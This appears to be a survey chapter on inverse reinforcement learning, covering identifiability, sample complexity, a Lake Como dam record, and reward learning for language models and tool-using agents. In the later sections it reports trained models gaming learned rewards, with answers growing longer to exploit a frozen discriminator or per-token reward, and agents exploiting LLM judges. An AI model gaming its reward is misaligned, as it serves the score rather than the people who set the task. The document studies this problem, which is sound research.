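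This example uses γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.8 for servicing, and values measured per unit of discounted time. The careful owner's behaviour, with a shortfall of zero, is consistent with any reward for running, R, up to 1.52. Watching this owner for longer would not give a lower limit. A careless owner who always runs the pump gets 0.526R, while servicing would give 0.8. If this owner's shortfall is at most 0.3, then 0.526R must be at least 0.5, so R is at least 0.95. Together, the two owners' behaviour narrows R to between 0.95 and 1.52.

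Adding an expert can never enlarge the set of rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues show that the set must shrink if the new expert's shortfall is below a certain limit. This limit is the share of time the new expert spends on untried combinations of state and action, divided by the number of combinations already seen. If earlier experts have covered 100 combinations and the new one spends 10 per cent of its time outside them, the limit is 0.001. This is less strict than it looks, because the paper scales all the rewards to add up to 1.

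Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that the experts can jointly identify the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if none of them comes close to that policy, provided their mistakes are varied enough to rule out the alternatives. Maximum entropy learning and methods that rank experts from worst to best do not have this guarantee. They construct data sets on which the error of each of those methods stays fixed while the error of their own method becomes as small as desired. They report that tests in grid worlds and in fine-tuning language models agree with the theory.

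A constant reward still passes every test, so they add further rules for choosing among the rewards that pass. The limits also have to be right. If someone declared that the careless owner falls short by at most 0.2, the reward for running would have to be at least 1.14, which excludes the true value of 1. The actual shortfall is 0.27, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the reward. Asking for a limit is therefore a kind of reward query, though a looser one than asking for an exact score, and someone has to answer it for every owner.

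## Learning from records that cannot be extended, from 2021

Even with unlimited data on an expert, an observer needs to know what the expert's other actions would have led to, and has to estimate this from a finite number of trials or recordings. Since 2021, several groups have worked out how much data this takes. The amount depends on whether the learner can restart the task, whether it can act at all, and whether the expert will answer questions.

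In 2021, Metelli and colleagues made the question precise by asking the learner for the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. In the pump example, let p be the chance that running breaks the pump. With the other rewards fixed as before, a reward R for running fits the owner's constant servicing if

$$R + 0.9\,(1-p)\times 8 \le 8,\qquad\text{or}\qquad R \le 0.8+7.2\,p$$

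Any error in p therefore becomes an error in the set. The true value of 0.1 gives the familiar limit of 1.52, but a learner that estimated p at 0.2 would accept rewards up to 2.24. How well it can estimate p depends on its access to pumps:

| Form of access | What the learner can do | What this requires for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator that starts anywhere | try any action in any state, as often as it likes | an accurate model of the pump |
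| Restarts from expert states | start from any state the expert reached | a pump in the same condition as on a recorded day |
| Ordinary episodes | act from the usual starting state to the end, then start again | a new pump for every episode |
| One unbroken run | act, with no restarts | the only pump |
| Fixed record | read what others did | nothing beyond the record |

### Simulators, restarts and episodes

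Metelli and colleagues assumed a simulator that the learner can start in any state. In 2023 they added lower bounds on the data that any method needs in this setting. Zhao, Wang and Bai point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) that these results measure error in every state, including states that no policy can reach. Measuring error this way makes sense only if the learner can start in any state.

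Most methods train a new policy for every reward they try, using a simulator that can only restart from the usual starting state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In a task with 50 steps and two possible actions at each, only one of about 10¹⁵ sequences might succeed. The standard algorithms use the demonstrations to choose the reward but not to guide the search for a policy, so they may have to search for that sequence even though the expert has demonstrated it.

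Swamy and colleagues instead restart the learner from states that the expert reached. Their simplest method works backwards:

1. Start in states that the expert reached at the last step, and choose a rule for that step.
2. Start one step earlier, try random actions, and follow the rule already chosen to the end. Use the results to choose a rule for this step.
3. Continue back to the first step.

At each step, the learner chooses the rule whose results are hardest to tell from the expert's under any of the candidate rewards. With T steps and |A| actions, the number of interactions it needs for one step is at most of the order of

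$$\frac{T^3|A|^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|\,|\mathcal F|}{\delta}$$

where ε is the error allowed at that step, |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, and δ is the chance of failure.

The errors can compound as they do in behavioural cloning, so the learner's total loss may be as large as εT². To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the horizon, ε must therefore be 0.1/T. With two actions, the learner needs about 400T⁶ interactions in total, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is less than 2ᵀ only for tasks of more than about 40 steps. At 100 steps, 400T⁶ is 4 × 10¹⁴ and 2ᵀ is about 10³⁰. Swamy and colleagues also propose a practical version that limits the compounding by mixing restarts from expert states with ordinary restarts. On simulated control tasks, it learned more efficiently than standard methods.

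Acting in the environment also helps a learner compensate for its own errors. In one of their examples, the expert always stays in the middle of three rows, and the goal is to stay out of the bottom row. Suppose the learner's rule for the second step sometimes moves it down a row. A learner that copies the expert goes straight on the first step, so a slip on the second puts it in the bottom row for the rest of the task. A learner that tries out the later steps notices the problem and moves up a row first, so the slip only returns it to the middle.

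Restarting from the expert's states is easy in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere. Even if the pump's record shows that it worked on a certain day in 2003, nobody can return the worn pump to its condition that day.

In ordinary episodes, the learner can still choose what to explore. Lindner and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that acts from the usual starting state and can also ask the expert what to do in the states it visits. Zhao and colleagues use the same setting. Their algorithm first explores widely, without any reward, to find a policy that reaches as much of the environment as possible. It then collects data with that policy and estimates the feasible set. The number of episodes it needs grows as

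$$\frac{H^4 S A\,\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}$$

where H is the length of an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and log 𝒩 measures the variety of rewards under consideration and is at most about S. Lindner and colleagues' result has nearly the same form, but Zhao and colleagues found cases in which its measure of error is zero although the estimated set of rewards is far from the true one.

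This polynomial growth is compatible with Swamy and colleagues' exponential lower bound because Zhao and colleagues measure growth in the number of states, S. If every sequence of choices in the lock leads to a different state, S is about 10¹⁵.

The guarantee applies only when ε is below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 2 × 10⁻²² for a pump with two states, two actions and 100-day episodes. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the effort grows than for planning an experiment, and the exploration would also break many pumps.

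### One trial and no restarts

None of these counts applies to a learner that gets only one run. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) call this setting single-life reinforcement learning in *You Only Live Once*. Their example is a robot that must retrieve an object from a collapsed building. It knows the building from before the disaster, but the obstacles are new, and nobody can reset or help it.

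The main difficulty they found is that standard algorithms struggle to recover from unfamiliar states. Their method therefore rewards the robot for returning to familiar ones. As in GAIL, a discriminator learns to tell the robot's current experience from earlier data, and the robot gets a higher reward when the two look alike. Earlier states with a higher estimated value count for more, so the reward also encourages the robot to move towards the goal. On several simulated tasks, methods of this kind succeeded 20 to 60 per cent more often than the alternatives.

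The method shows that a learned imitation reward can guide an agent that is never reset, but it does not solve the pump problem. The robot's single trial still ends when it completes the task. The learned reward also helps only if the agent can return to familiar states, which it cannot do once the pump has broken.

### What a fixed record can establish

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, ask which rewards a learner can be certain about when it has only a fixed record and cannot try actions itself. They first relax the definition of a feasible reward, requiring only that the expert's policy is optimal from the start of the task. Earlier work required the policy to be optimal in every state, which the learner cannot check in states that the expert never visits.

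The learner cannot recover even this set if the record leaves out some actions, no matter how long the record is. It can still bound the set from inside and outside. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under all transition probabilities consistent with the record, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one possibility. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can bound the true set more tightly from the same kind of data.

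If the record in the pump example comes only from the owner who always services the pump, the chance p that running breaks it could be anything from 0 to 1. By the formula above, a reward for running is certain to fit if it is at most 0.8 and might fit if it is at most 8. The true limit of 1.52 lies between these bounds, and another ten years of servicing would not change either bound.

The inner limit of 0.8 equals the reward for servicing, which illustrates a general result that Lazzati and colleagues call "a bitter lesson". If the only data come from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, every reward in the inner set rates that action at least as highly as any other. The learner can therefore never be sure that the expert gave up an immediate reward to avoid a later loss, which is the reason for servicing a pump. A learner that uses a reward from the inner set will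 also never strictly prefer running to servicing on a new pump that cannot break. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning then comes close to behavioural cloning and shares its limitations.

A second record can solve this problem. Suppose another owner ran pumps of the same model 100 times and had ten breakdowns. The best estimate of p is 0.1, but with 95 per cent confidence it could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent. At that confidence level, a reward for running the pump fits if it is at most 1.16 and does not fit if it is above 2.10. The data are not enough to tell whether rewards in between fit. The inner set now includes rewards at which the owner would rather run the pump but services it to avoid a breakdown.

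Lazzati and colleagues' method PIRLO reports these two cautious limits, while a simpler method, IRLO, treats the best estimate as exact. If 13 of the 100 pumps had broken by chance, IRLO would wrongly accept rewards of up to 1.74 for running. PIRLO needs more data, and the extra amount grows with the sixth power of the episode length. But with high probability, every reward in its inner set makes the expert's policy exactly optimal, even when the estimate of p is poor. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO to check the output of other methods, because it sorts proposed rewards into those that fit, those that don't, and those that the data cannot decide.

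The expert's record may not need to be very long. It has to include every state the expert reaches, but one visit to each is enough if the expert always takes the same action in a given state. If the rarest state turns up in 1 per cent of runs, about 300 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Most of the data are needed to learn which states the actions lead to.

### Coverage and pessimism

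Zhao and colleagues also work from a fixed record, but they make the learner cautious so that it doesn't act on an overestimated reward. If a learner underestimates the reward for running the pump, it services the pump and loses nothing. If it overestimates the reward as 2, it runs the pump and gets 5.3 instead of 8. Such overestimates are more likely for actions that seldom appear in the record, because their estimates vary most.

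Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of each action. The penalty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the action appears in the record, and it is largest for actions that never appear. With high probability, the estimated reward r̂ is then never above the true reward r. Let π\* be the best policy under r and π̂ the best policy under r̂. If the two rewards give π\* values that differ by at most ε, then

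$$V^{\hat\pi}(r)\;\ge\;V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\;\ge\;V^{\pi^*}(\hat r)\;\ge\;V^{\pi^*}(r)-\epsilon$$

The first step holds because r̂ is never too high, the second because π̂ is the best policy for r̂, and the third because r̂ is accurate where π\* goes. With the penalty, the record therefore has to cover only the actions of one good policy, rather than every action that might look good by mistake.

A coefficient C\* measures this coverage. For each step, state and action, it compares how often the policy of interest gets there with how often the recorded behaviour did, and averages the ratios. If the recorded owner runs the pump on one day in 100, the ratio for always running it is 100 on the first day. If the owner never runs it, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for that policy. Otherwise, the number of recorded episodes needed grows as

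$$\frac{H^4 S\,C^*\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}$$

Apart from log 𝒩, this is about the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning from a fixed record with visible rewards. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that the inverse problem is not much harder in this setting. Lazzati and colleagues object that the guarantee is only for near-optimal behaviour and needs a record close to what the expert does. They argue that a learner that has seen the expert's actions can always produce a reward that fits, by giving 0 to those actions and −1 to all others. That reward only describes the behaviour and would be of no use for a different pump.

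All of these bounds are stated in terms of the number of independent episodes that start in the same way, and neither paper proves anything about how much can be learned from a single long record.

### Asking an expert who makes mistakes

If an expert sometimes makes mistakes, being able to ask the expert questions helps a learner much more than having recordings. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, prove that a learner with only recordings of such an expert may need a number of recordings that doubles with every extra step in the task, while a learner that can ask questions avoids this. They note that the gap is much smaller for experts who make no mistakes.

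A noisy expert seldom shows the learner the whole intended path. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the expert picks the intended action with probability 5/8. Only one recorded run in 12,000 then follows the intended path to the end. With 50 steps, it is one in 16 billion. A learner that can query the expert could instead work out the intended path one step at a time. About 150 answers per step are enough to tell which action the expert favours, so 20 steps take about 3,000 answers.

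Those answers depend on restarts, because the learner has to return to the same point 150 times. Their quality also depends on which state the learner is in. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of a human driver, who can say with confidence what to do in familiar traffic but not in an emergency. Their algorithm therefore requires the expert to be reliable only in the states that an error-free version of the expert would reach. On a simulated pole-balancing task, it performed as well as learners that query the expert at every step, but used far fewer queries.

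*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) describes a learner that asks the expert about a state only if it is unfamiliar, meaning far from the states the expert has already labelled. On simulated robots, it performed at least as well as the expert with up to 96 per cent fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method that asks about every state the learner visits. The learner asks its questions only after completing an episode. The expert therefore does not have to take over in real time, but for a pump, the advice would come after the breakdown. Plaut and colleagues' agents also ask about unfamiliar situations, but they ask before they act.

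### Sixty-five years of a dam

Real records rarely come with an expert to question or an environment to experiment in. *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) studied one such record, the daily level, inflow and release of water at Lake Como in northern Italy from 1946 to 2010. The dam's operator has to balance two interests. Farmers downstream want the lake to store snowmelt for the summer, but a fuller lake is more likely to flood the city of Como.

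They assumed that the operator's reward was a weighted sum of three features, for meeting water demand, avoiding floods and avoiding droughts, and tried to find the weights. (The printed formula for the demand feature measures the release above demand instead of the shortfall, which is probably a slip.) Their method first fits a rule that predicts each day's release from the lake level, the previous day's inflow, the day's demand and the last two releases. It then uses the fact that no small change to an optimal rule can improve the total reward. Suppose releasing slightly more water would improve the flood score by 2 and worsen the demand score by 3. The operator's rule can be optimal only if these effects cancel, so the weights must be 0.6 for floods and 0.4 for demand.

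The method uses recorded departures from the fitted rule to estimate the effects, so it needs no simulator or experiments. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a rule to be optimal, because a rule that no small change improves may still be far from the best one.

Over the whole record, the estimated weights were 0.47 for floods, 0.34 for demand and 0.19 for droughts. Likmeta and colleagues then divided the record into five periods to look for changes over time. They treated each year as a separate trajectory, although the lake starts each year at the level where it ended the previous one.

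| Period | Estimated preference | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1949 and 1950–1959 | mainly to avoid floods | the dam was new |
| 1960–1988 | demand 0.47, floods 0.33 | a long stable period |
| 1989–2002 | floods 0.94 | the highest flood on record came in 1987, and others followed |
| 2003–2010 | droughts 0.59, demand 0.41 | extreme droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006 |

The dam is an unusually good case for checking such results without acting. Tomorrow's storage is today's storage plus the inflow minus the release, so anyone can replay the recorded inflows with different releases and calculate what would have happened. Giuliani and colleagues had earlier worked out the best possible compromises between flood control and water supply. The operator's record is close to these compromises and towards the side that favours flood control, which agrees with the weights for the whole period.

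The evidence for the five periods is weaker. The statistical fit supported four or five, and Likmeta and colleagues chose five because it was the easiest to interpret, so the match with the history of floods and droughts partly results from that choice. They also could not explain why the flood-averse period begins in 1989 rather than 1988, the year after the great flood.

The extreme weights in the last two periods need particular caution. Likmeta and colleagues warn that a weight close to 1 on a single feature is often a sign of badly designed features. If the releases barely affect one of the scores, small changes to the rule barely change that score, and putting all the weight on it satisfies the condition automatically. A weight of 0.94 on floods could therefore mean that the operator cared about little else, or that the flood score hardly responded to the releases in those years.

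### Missing information in other records

Likmeta and colleagues also applied their method to Twitter, where a user's feed never ends. They collected 468,304 tweets from 14 accounts and the accounts they followed, over about three months, and tried to infer why users repost some tweets and not others. The data did not include which tweets each user saw, so the researchers assumed that each user had a 1 per cent chance of seeing any given tweet, and cut the result into sequences of 20. One group of four accounts put most of its weight on popularity, and the researchers found that most of these accounts were commercial when they looked them up. This supports the grouping, but a tweet the user never saw looks the same in these data as one the user chose not to repost.

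A simulator makes checking easier, but a failed check can still be hard to interpret. In a third study, Likmeta and colleagues sorted ten motorway drivers into four groups by their inferred rewards and trained a new policy on each group's reward. For one group, the trained policy earned less of that reward than the drivers did. Likmeta and colleagues attributed this to the training rather than the reward. In a hospital or at a dam, nobody could have discovered the problem by trying the policy.

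In medicine, the missing information is usually what would have happened under a different treatment. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) used records of intensive care patients to infer what doctors aim for when they take patients off a ventilator and adjust their sedation. Their estimates suggest that doctors pay more attention to stable vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate, than to measures of oxygen. They checked the inferred reward by comparing the decisions it implied with those the doctors had made. Agreement shows that the reward predicts doctors' behaviour, but not that it describes their aims. There is also no equation like the lake's for calculating how a patient would have responded if the ventilator had been removed earlier.

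Google Maps provides a much larger record that is also easier to check. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes learning drivers' preferences from a data set with hundreds of millions of road segments and recorded trips. The inferred reward improved suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent, measured by how well they matched the routes people took. As in the Pittsburgh taxi study, every trip has a known destination and the road map supplies the dynamics, so researchers can test the reward on complete trips they have set aside, without anyone having to drive.

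## Language models and agents that keep running, from 2024

A language model answering a question fits the standard setup of inverse reinforcement learning better than a driver or a dam operator does. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers can give it the same question as often as they like. Since 2024, several groups have learned rewards from example answers or recovered the reward behind a trained model. But people now also let language models operate websites, files and command lines over long periods, where most of these advantages disappear.

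### One answer as an episode

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe generating an answer as an MDP with its reward missing. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each transition just appends that token to the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. In their example, the model continues the prompt "The color of the sky" with "is" and then "blue".

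A special end token leads to an absorbing state. It works like the termination condition in a robot task, except that the model triggers it by generating the token. Generation also stops at two time limits, the maximum number of new tokens and the size of the context window.

A discount factor γ below 1 makes a correct answer worth more when it is shorter. At γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300. At γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer is worth 0.74 after 300 tokens and practically nothing after 300,000.

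Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, is behavioural cloning. If the clone errs with probability ε on the expert's own texts, the bound on its expected mistakes over T tokens grows as T²ε. If the expert also corrects texts that the learner wrote, the bound grows only as Tε. With 500 tokens and ε = 0.0001, the first bound is 25 mistakes and the second is 0.05. The second approach requires querying the expert. It also queries the environment, but this is harmless because a bad draft does no damage and the next prompt starts afresh.

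### Learning a reward from example answers

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, proposed learning from demonstrations because the usual data, people's preferences between answers, are noisy and expensive and can raise privacy concerns. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, using example summaries, translations and solutions to school mathematics problems. For each example token, their main method minimises

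$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The bracket is the expression Cao and colleagues derived for every reward that fits a noisy expert, where v can be any function of the state. Squaring it penalises large rewards, so the method favours a reward that fits the examples and is small on them. When λ = 0, only the first term remains, and the method is behavioural cloning.

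The method slightly improved task scores and made answers more varied. No true reward is known for summaries, so Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the learned rewards with standard quality scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. Rewards extracted from ordinary fine-tuning had correlations near zero. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the figure for mathematics is low because only the final number counts towards the score.

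Training the model on text it had generated itself barely improved the scores. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a model that can only append text cannot return exactly to the expert's path after a mistake, so this training cannot teach it to recover. The mistake stays in the answer, although anyone can start over by sending the prompt again. They mention a backspace action as one remedy.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses a reward simple enough to inspect. It depends on eight features of a complete answer, including its helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. A discriminator learns to tell example answers from the model's own, as in GAIL, and the logarithm of its output is the reward. Although the title refers to imitating humans, another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the examples, for either adults or children. The table shows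 how often an automatic judge preferred the trained Qwen2.5-3B to the original model, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the examples | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

The learned reward therefore improved the model beyond what copying alone had achieved. The advantage was less clear with a second model, Gemma. Fine-tuning followed by the learned reward won 61.8 per cent of comparisons, but fine-tuning followed by a plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9 per cent. Wiliński and colleagues caution that their single judge may favour certain styles or lengths.

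*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses a similar contest to train models to reason. A critic learns to tell expert answers from the model's, and both the critic and the model write out their reasoning first.

### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

When the expert is a trained model, researchers can choose its reward and check whether a method recovers that reward. The usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it.

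Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward that separates non-toxic from toxic text by a wide margin. The recovered rewards classified 84 and 89 per cent of 500 test sentences correctly. However, the training sentences were already labelled toxic or non-toxic, so the method was given part of what it had to recover.

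Training on the recovered reward worked about as well as training on the original. In the smaller model, the recovered reward lowered the probability of toxic output from 12.4 per cent to 6.2 per cent, and the original reward lowered it to 6.7 per cent. In the larger model, both rewards lowered it only from 23.7 per cent to about 22 per cent.

Eight of the rewards recovered from the smaller model classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly punished toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But an auditor who wants to know what the model was trained to do faces the familiar identifiability problem.

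Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and five known reward models. They assume that training multiplies the probability of an answer by e^{R}, where R is its reward on a suitable scale, and divides by a number Z that depends only on the prompt. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible answer. They avoid this by mixing one answer from the trained model with four from the untrained model and asking a network to pick out the trained model's answer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is answer i is proportional to the ratio of the two models' probabilities, e^{R_i}/Z. All five answers share the same prompt, so Z cancels:

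$$P(i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The results do not support the introduction's claim of at least 0.89 throughout. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons with the originals, where 50 per cent would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

The cancellation requires both models to answer the same prompt, and the method used about 50,000 such comparisons. The expert can be queried this many times because it is a program that can start again from any text.

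### Do longer answers earn more?

In robot tasks, a learner could infer much of the goal from when episodes ended, and a positive reward at every step could encourage it to delay the end. Similarly, a language model that gets a positive reward for every token may gain by delaying the end token.

In *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the model wrote longer and longer answers of declining quality as training went on. Each token's reward was the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under a fine-tuned model to its probability under the original model, so no separate reward had to be learned. A token whose probability rose from 0.4 to 0.5 gets 0.22, so 100 such tokens get 22 in total and 500 get 112. When the fine-tuned model writes the text itself, the expected reward at each step cannot be negative. Zhang and colleagues then gave the whole sum at the end token, and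 the answers stopped getting longer.

They conclude that the model no longer had an incentive to write more. But the logarithms add up to the same total in both versions, and with their discount factor of 1 the same answers are best. The change must have worked through how the training algorithm assigns credit to individual tokens. *LaSeR* (2025) reports that this kind of total tends to rise with length. In 32 attempts at one competition mathematics problem, the longer attempts tended to have higher totals, although wrong solutions are generally longer than correct ones. Giving the reward at the end may therefore reduce the incentive's effect under one algorithm without removing the incentive.

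Wiliński and colleagues score whole answers, so their model gets no reward just for delaying the end. It still learned to write too much when they fitted the discriminator once and then froze it. The discriminator gave length a positive weight, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 in the examples. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's answer above an expert's in about 92 per cent of random pairs, but the judge preferred the model to its original version only 58.1 per cent of the time. Refitting the discriminator during training kept answers near 648 tokens and raised the judge's preference rate to the 85.8 per cent shown in the table. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with rates of 83.7 per cent for a frozen discriminator and 84.6 per cent with refitting.

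In that experiment, length was a feature to exploit rather than information conveyed by the ending. Beigi and colleagues found 22 features behind a similar bias in a reward, including restatement, needless caveats and padded lists. Wulfmeier and colleagues sum rewards over all the tokens in a text, so length may also explain some of their correlations. The main results of Joselowitz and colleagues do not separate the effect of length from that of toxicity.

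Giving the reward at the end token and scoring whole answers both require the answer to end, so a model that never finishes would never receive a reward.

### When the text is only part of the state

Suppose the pump's owner connects a language model to the pump's controls and to an email account. The model still reads and writes a growing text, and the owner can delete the last ten lines and have it continue from there. This restores the earlier text, but it does not repair the pump or unsend an email to a supplier.

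*HarnessBridge* (June 2026) describes language model agents that already browse websites, write software and operate command lines over many turns, and it calls keeping them stable over long runs an open problem. Errors spread, old information stays in the text, and agents repeat tool calls. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) notes that every tool call can change the state of the task and so affect later decisions.

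The dynamics are no longer known either, because a tool's output is added to the text and the model cannot predict what that output will be. The text may also leave out something important. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models for agents that operate computers, represents each observation by a single screenshot, and two computers can show the same screen even if backups on one of them stopped working last week.

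A run may end because the agent decides it has finished, because it runs out of money for computing, or because an operator stops it. The endings carry no information about the reward if the operator stops the agent every evening, but they carry a lot if the operator stops it only when something goes wrong. A learner needs information about why the runs ended before it can use the endings as evidence.

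Beigi and colleagues' comparison also becomes difficult with only one pump. The trained and untrained agents cannot both start from the same state, because the first to act changes what the second finds. Demonstrations also take much longer. If each of Wiliński and colleagues' 4,000 examples were a person's eight-hour workday, recording them would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. Someone would also have to judge the results, which is hard when a neglected pump may look fine for months.

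| | One answer | Agent that keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| State | the text so far | the text, and everything relevant that it leaves out |
| Dynamics | a token joins the text | depend on tools, machines and other people |
| Reset | send the prompt again | possible only for things that someone can restore |
| End | the end token or a length limit | chosen by the agent or an operator, or none |
| Judging the result | read the answer | follow long work whose effects may appear later |

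### Attempts with agents

Very little published work appears to infer a reward from demonstrations by agents that use tools for hours or days. One of the nearest examples is a small experiment by Kim and colleagues, whose method does not need an optimal expert. A language model learns to write out calculations in which each line needs a particular arithmetic tool. Each demonstrator knows only one tool and writes "unknown" where another is needed, so the learner has to combine demonstrations from several incomplete experts. The experiment tests learning from flawed demonstrations, but the task is a written calculation that anyone can restart.

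Larger projects use demonstrations mainly as examples for agents to copy. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes recordings of people using computers as extremely expensive and slow to collect, and uses online tutorial videos instead. A model trained on more than 600,000 recorded screen changes infers which action led from one screen to the next in these videos. Adding the resulting demonstrations to an agent's prompt improved its success rate on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, by up to three percentage points. The method infers actions but not a reward. Tutorials also mostly show work that goes well, so they seldom show what other actions would have done.

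Other researchers get the reward from a language model that acts as a judge. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) lists complex dynamics and rare, delayed rewards among the main difficulties of training agents. It cites DeepTravel, in which a language model scores each action as well as the final result. The judge can answer reward queries much faster than a person could, but the agent may learn to exploit it, much as Wiliński and colleagues' model exploited a frozen discriminator.

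*Choosing Before Acting* estimates the value of a tool call before the agent makes it, which is more useful than a later score when the action is irreversible. The estimates come from recorded tool use, a simulator and comparisons by a language model. The method improved tool choice and task success on three benchmarks. Like the agents that ask a person for help, it is designed to prevent mistakes, but it relies on the simulator and the language model to detect them.

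### Simulated workplaces

Developers can restore episodes by building a copy of a workplace and resetting it after every attempt. Researchers can then replay a task, compare two agents from the same state and let a learner practise without doing damage. Benchmarks already work roughly like this, because a fair test has to start every agent from the same point. *CUARewardBench* gives every run a terminal state, and one evaluation in *Watch and Learn* stops the agent after 15 steps.

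There is little evidence on whether a reward learned in a simulated workplace still works in a real one. In *Watch and Learn*, videos of real computer use helped agents on a benchmark, which is transfer in the opposite direction. The gains in *Choosing Before Acting* were also measured on benchmarks, and they do not show how an agent would do in an office where clients and colleagues react to it.

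Short tests can also miss rare mistakes. Suppose an agent does something irreversible on one working day in 1,000. A test of 200 simulated five-day weeks has a 37 per cent chance of never showing the mistake. Over three years of real work, or about 750 working days, the agent has a 53 per cent chance of making it at least once. Longer tests are practical because simulated days take little time and a reset undoes the damage, but they help only if the simulator includes whatever causes the mistake.

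An omission in the simulator can also distort the inferred reward. If a pump simulator omits breakdowns, a learner trained on recordings of a careful owner will attribute the owner's caution to a dislike of running the pump.
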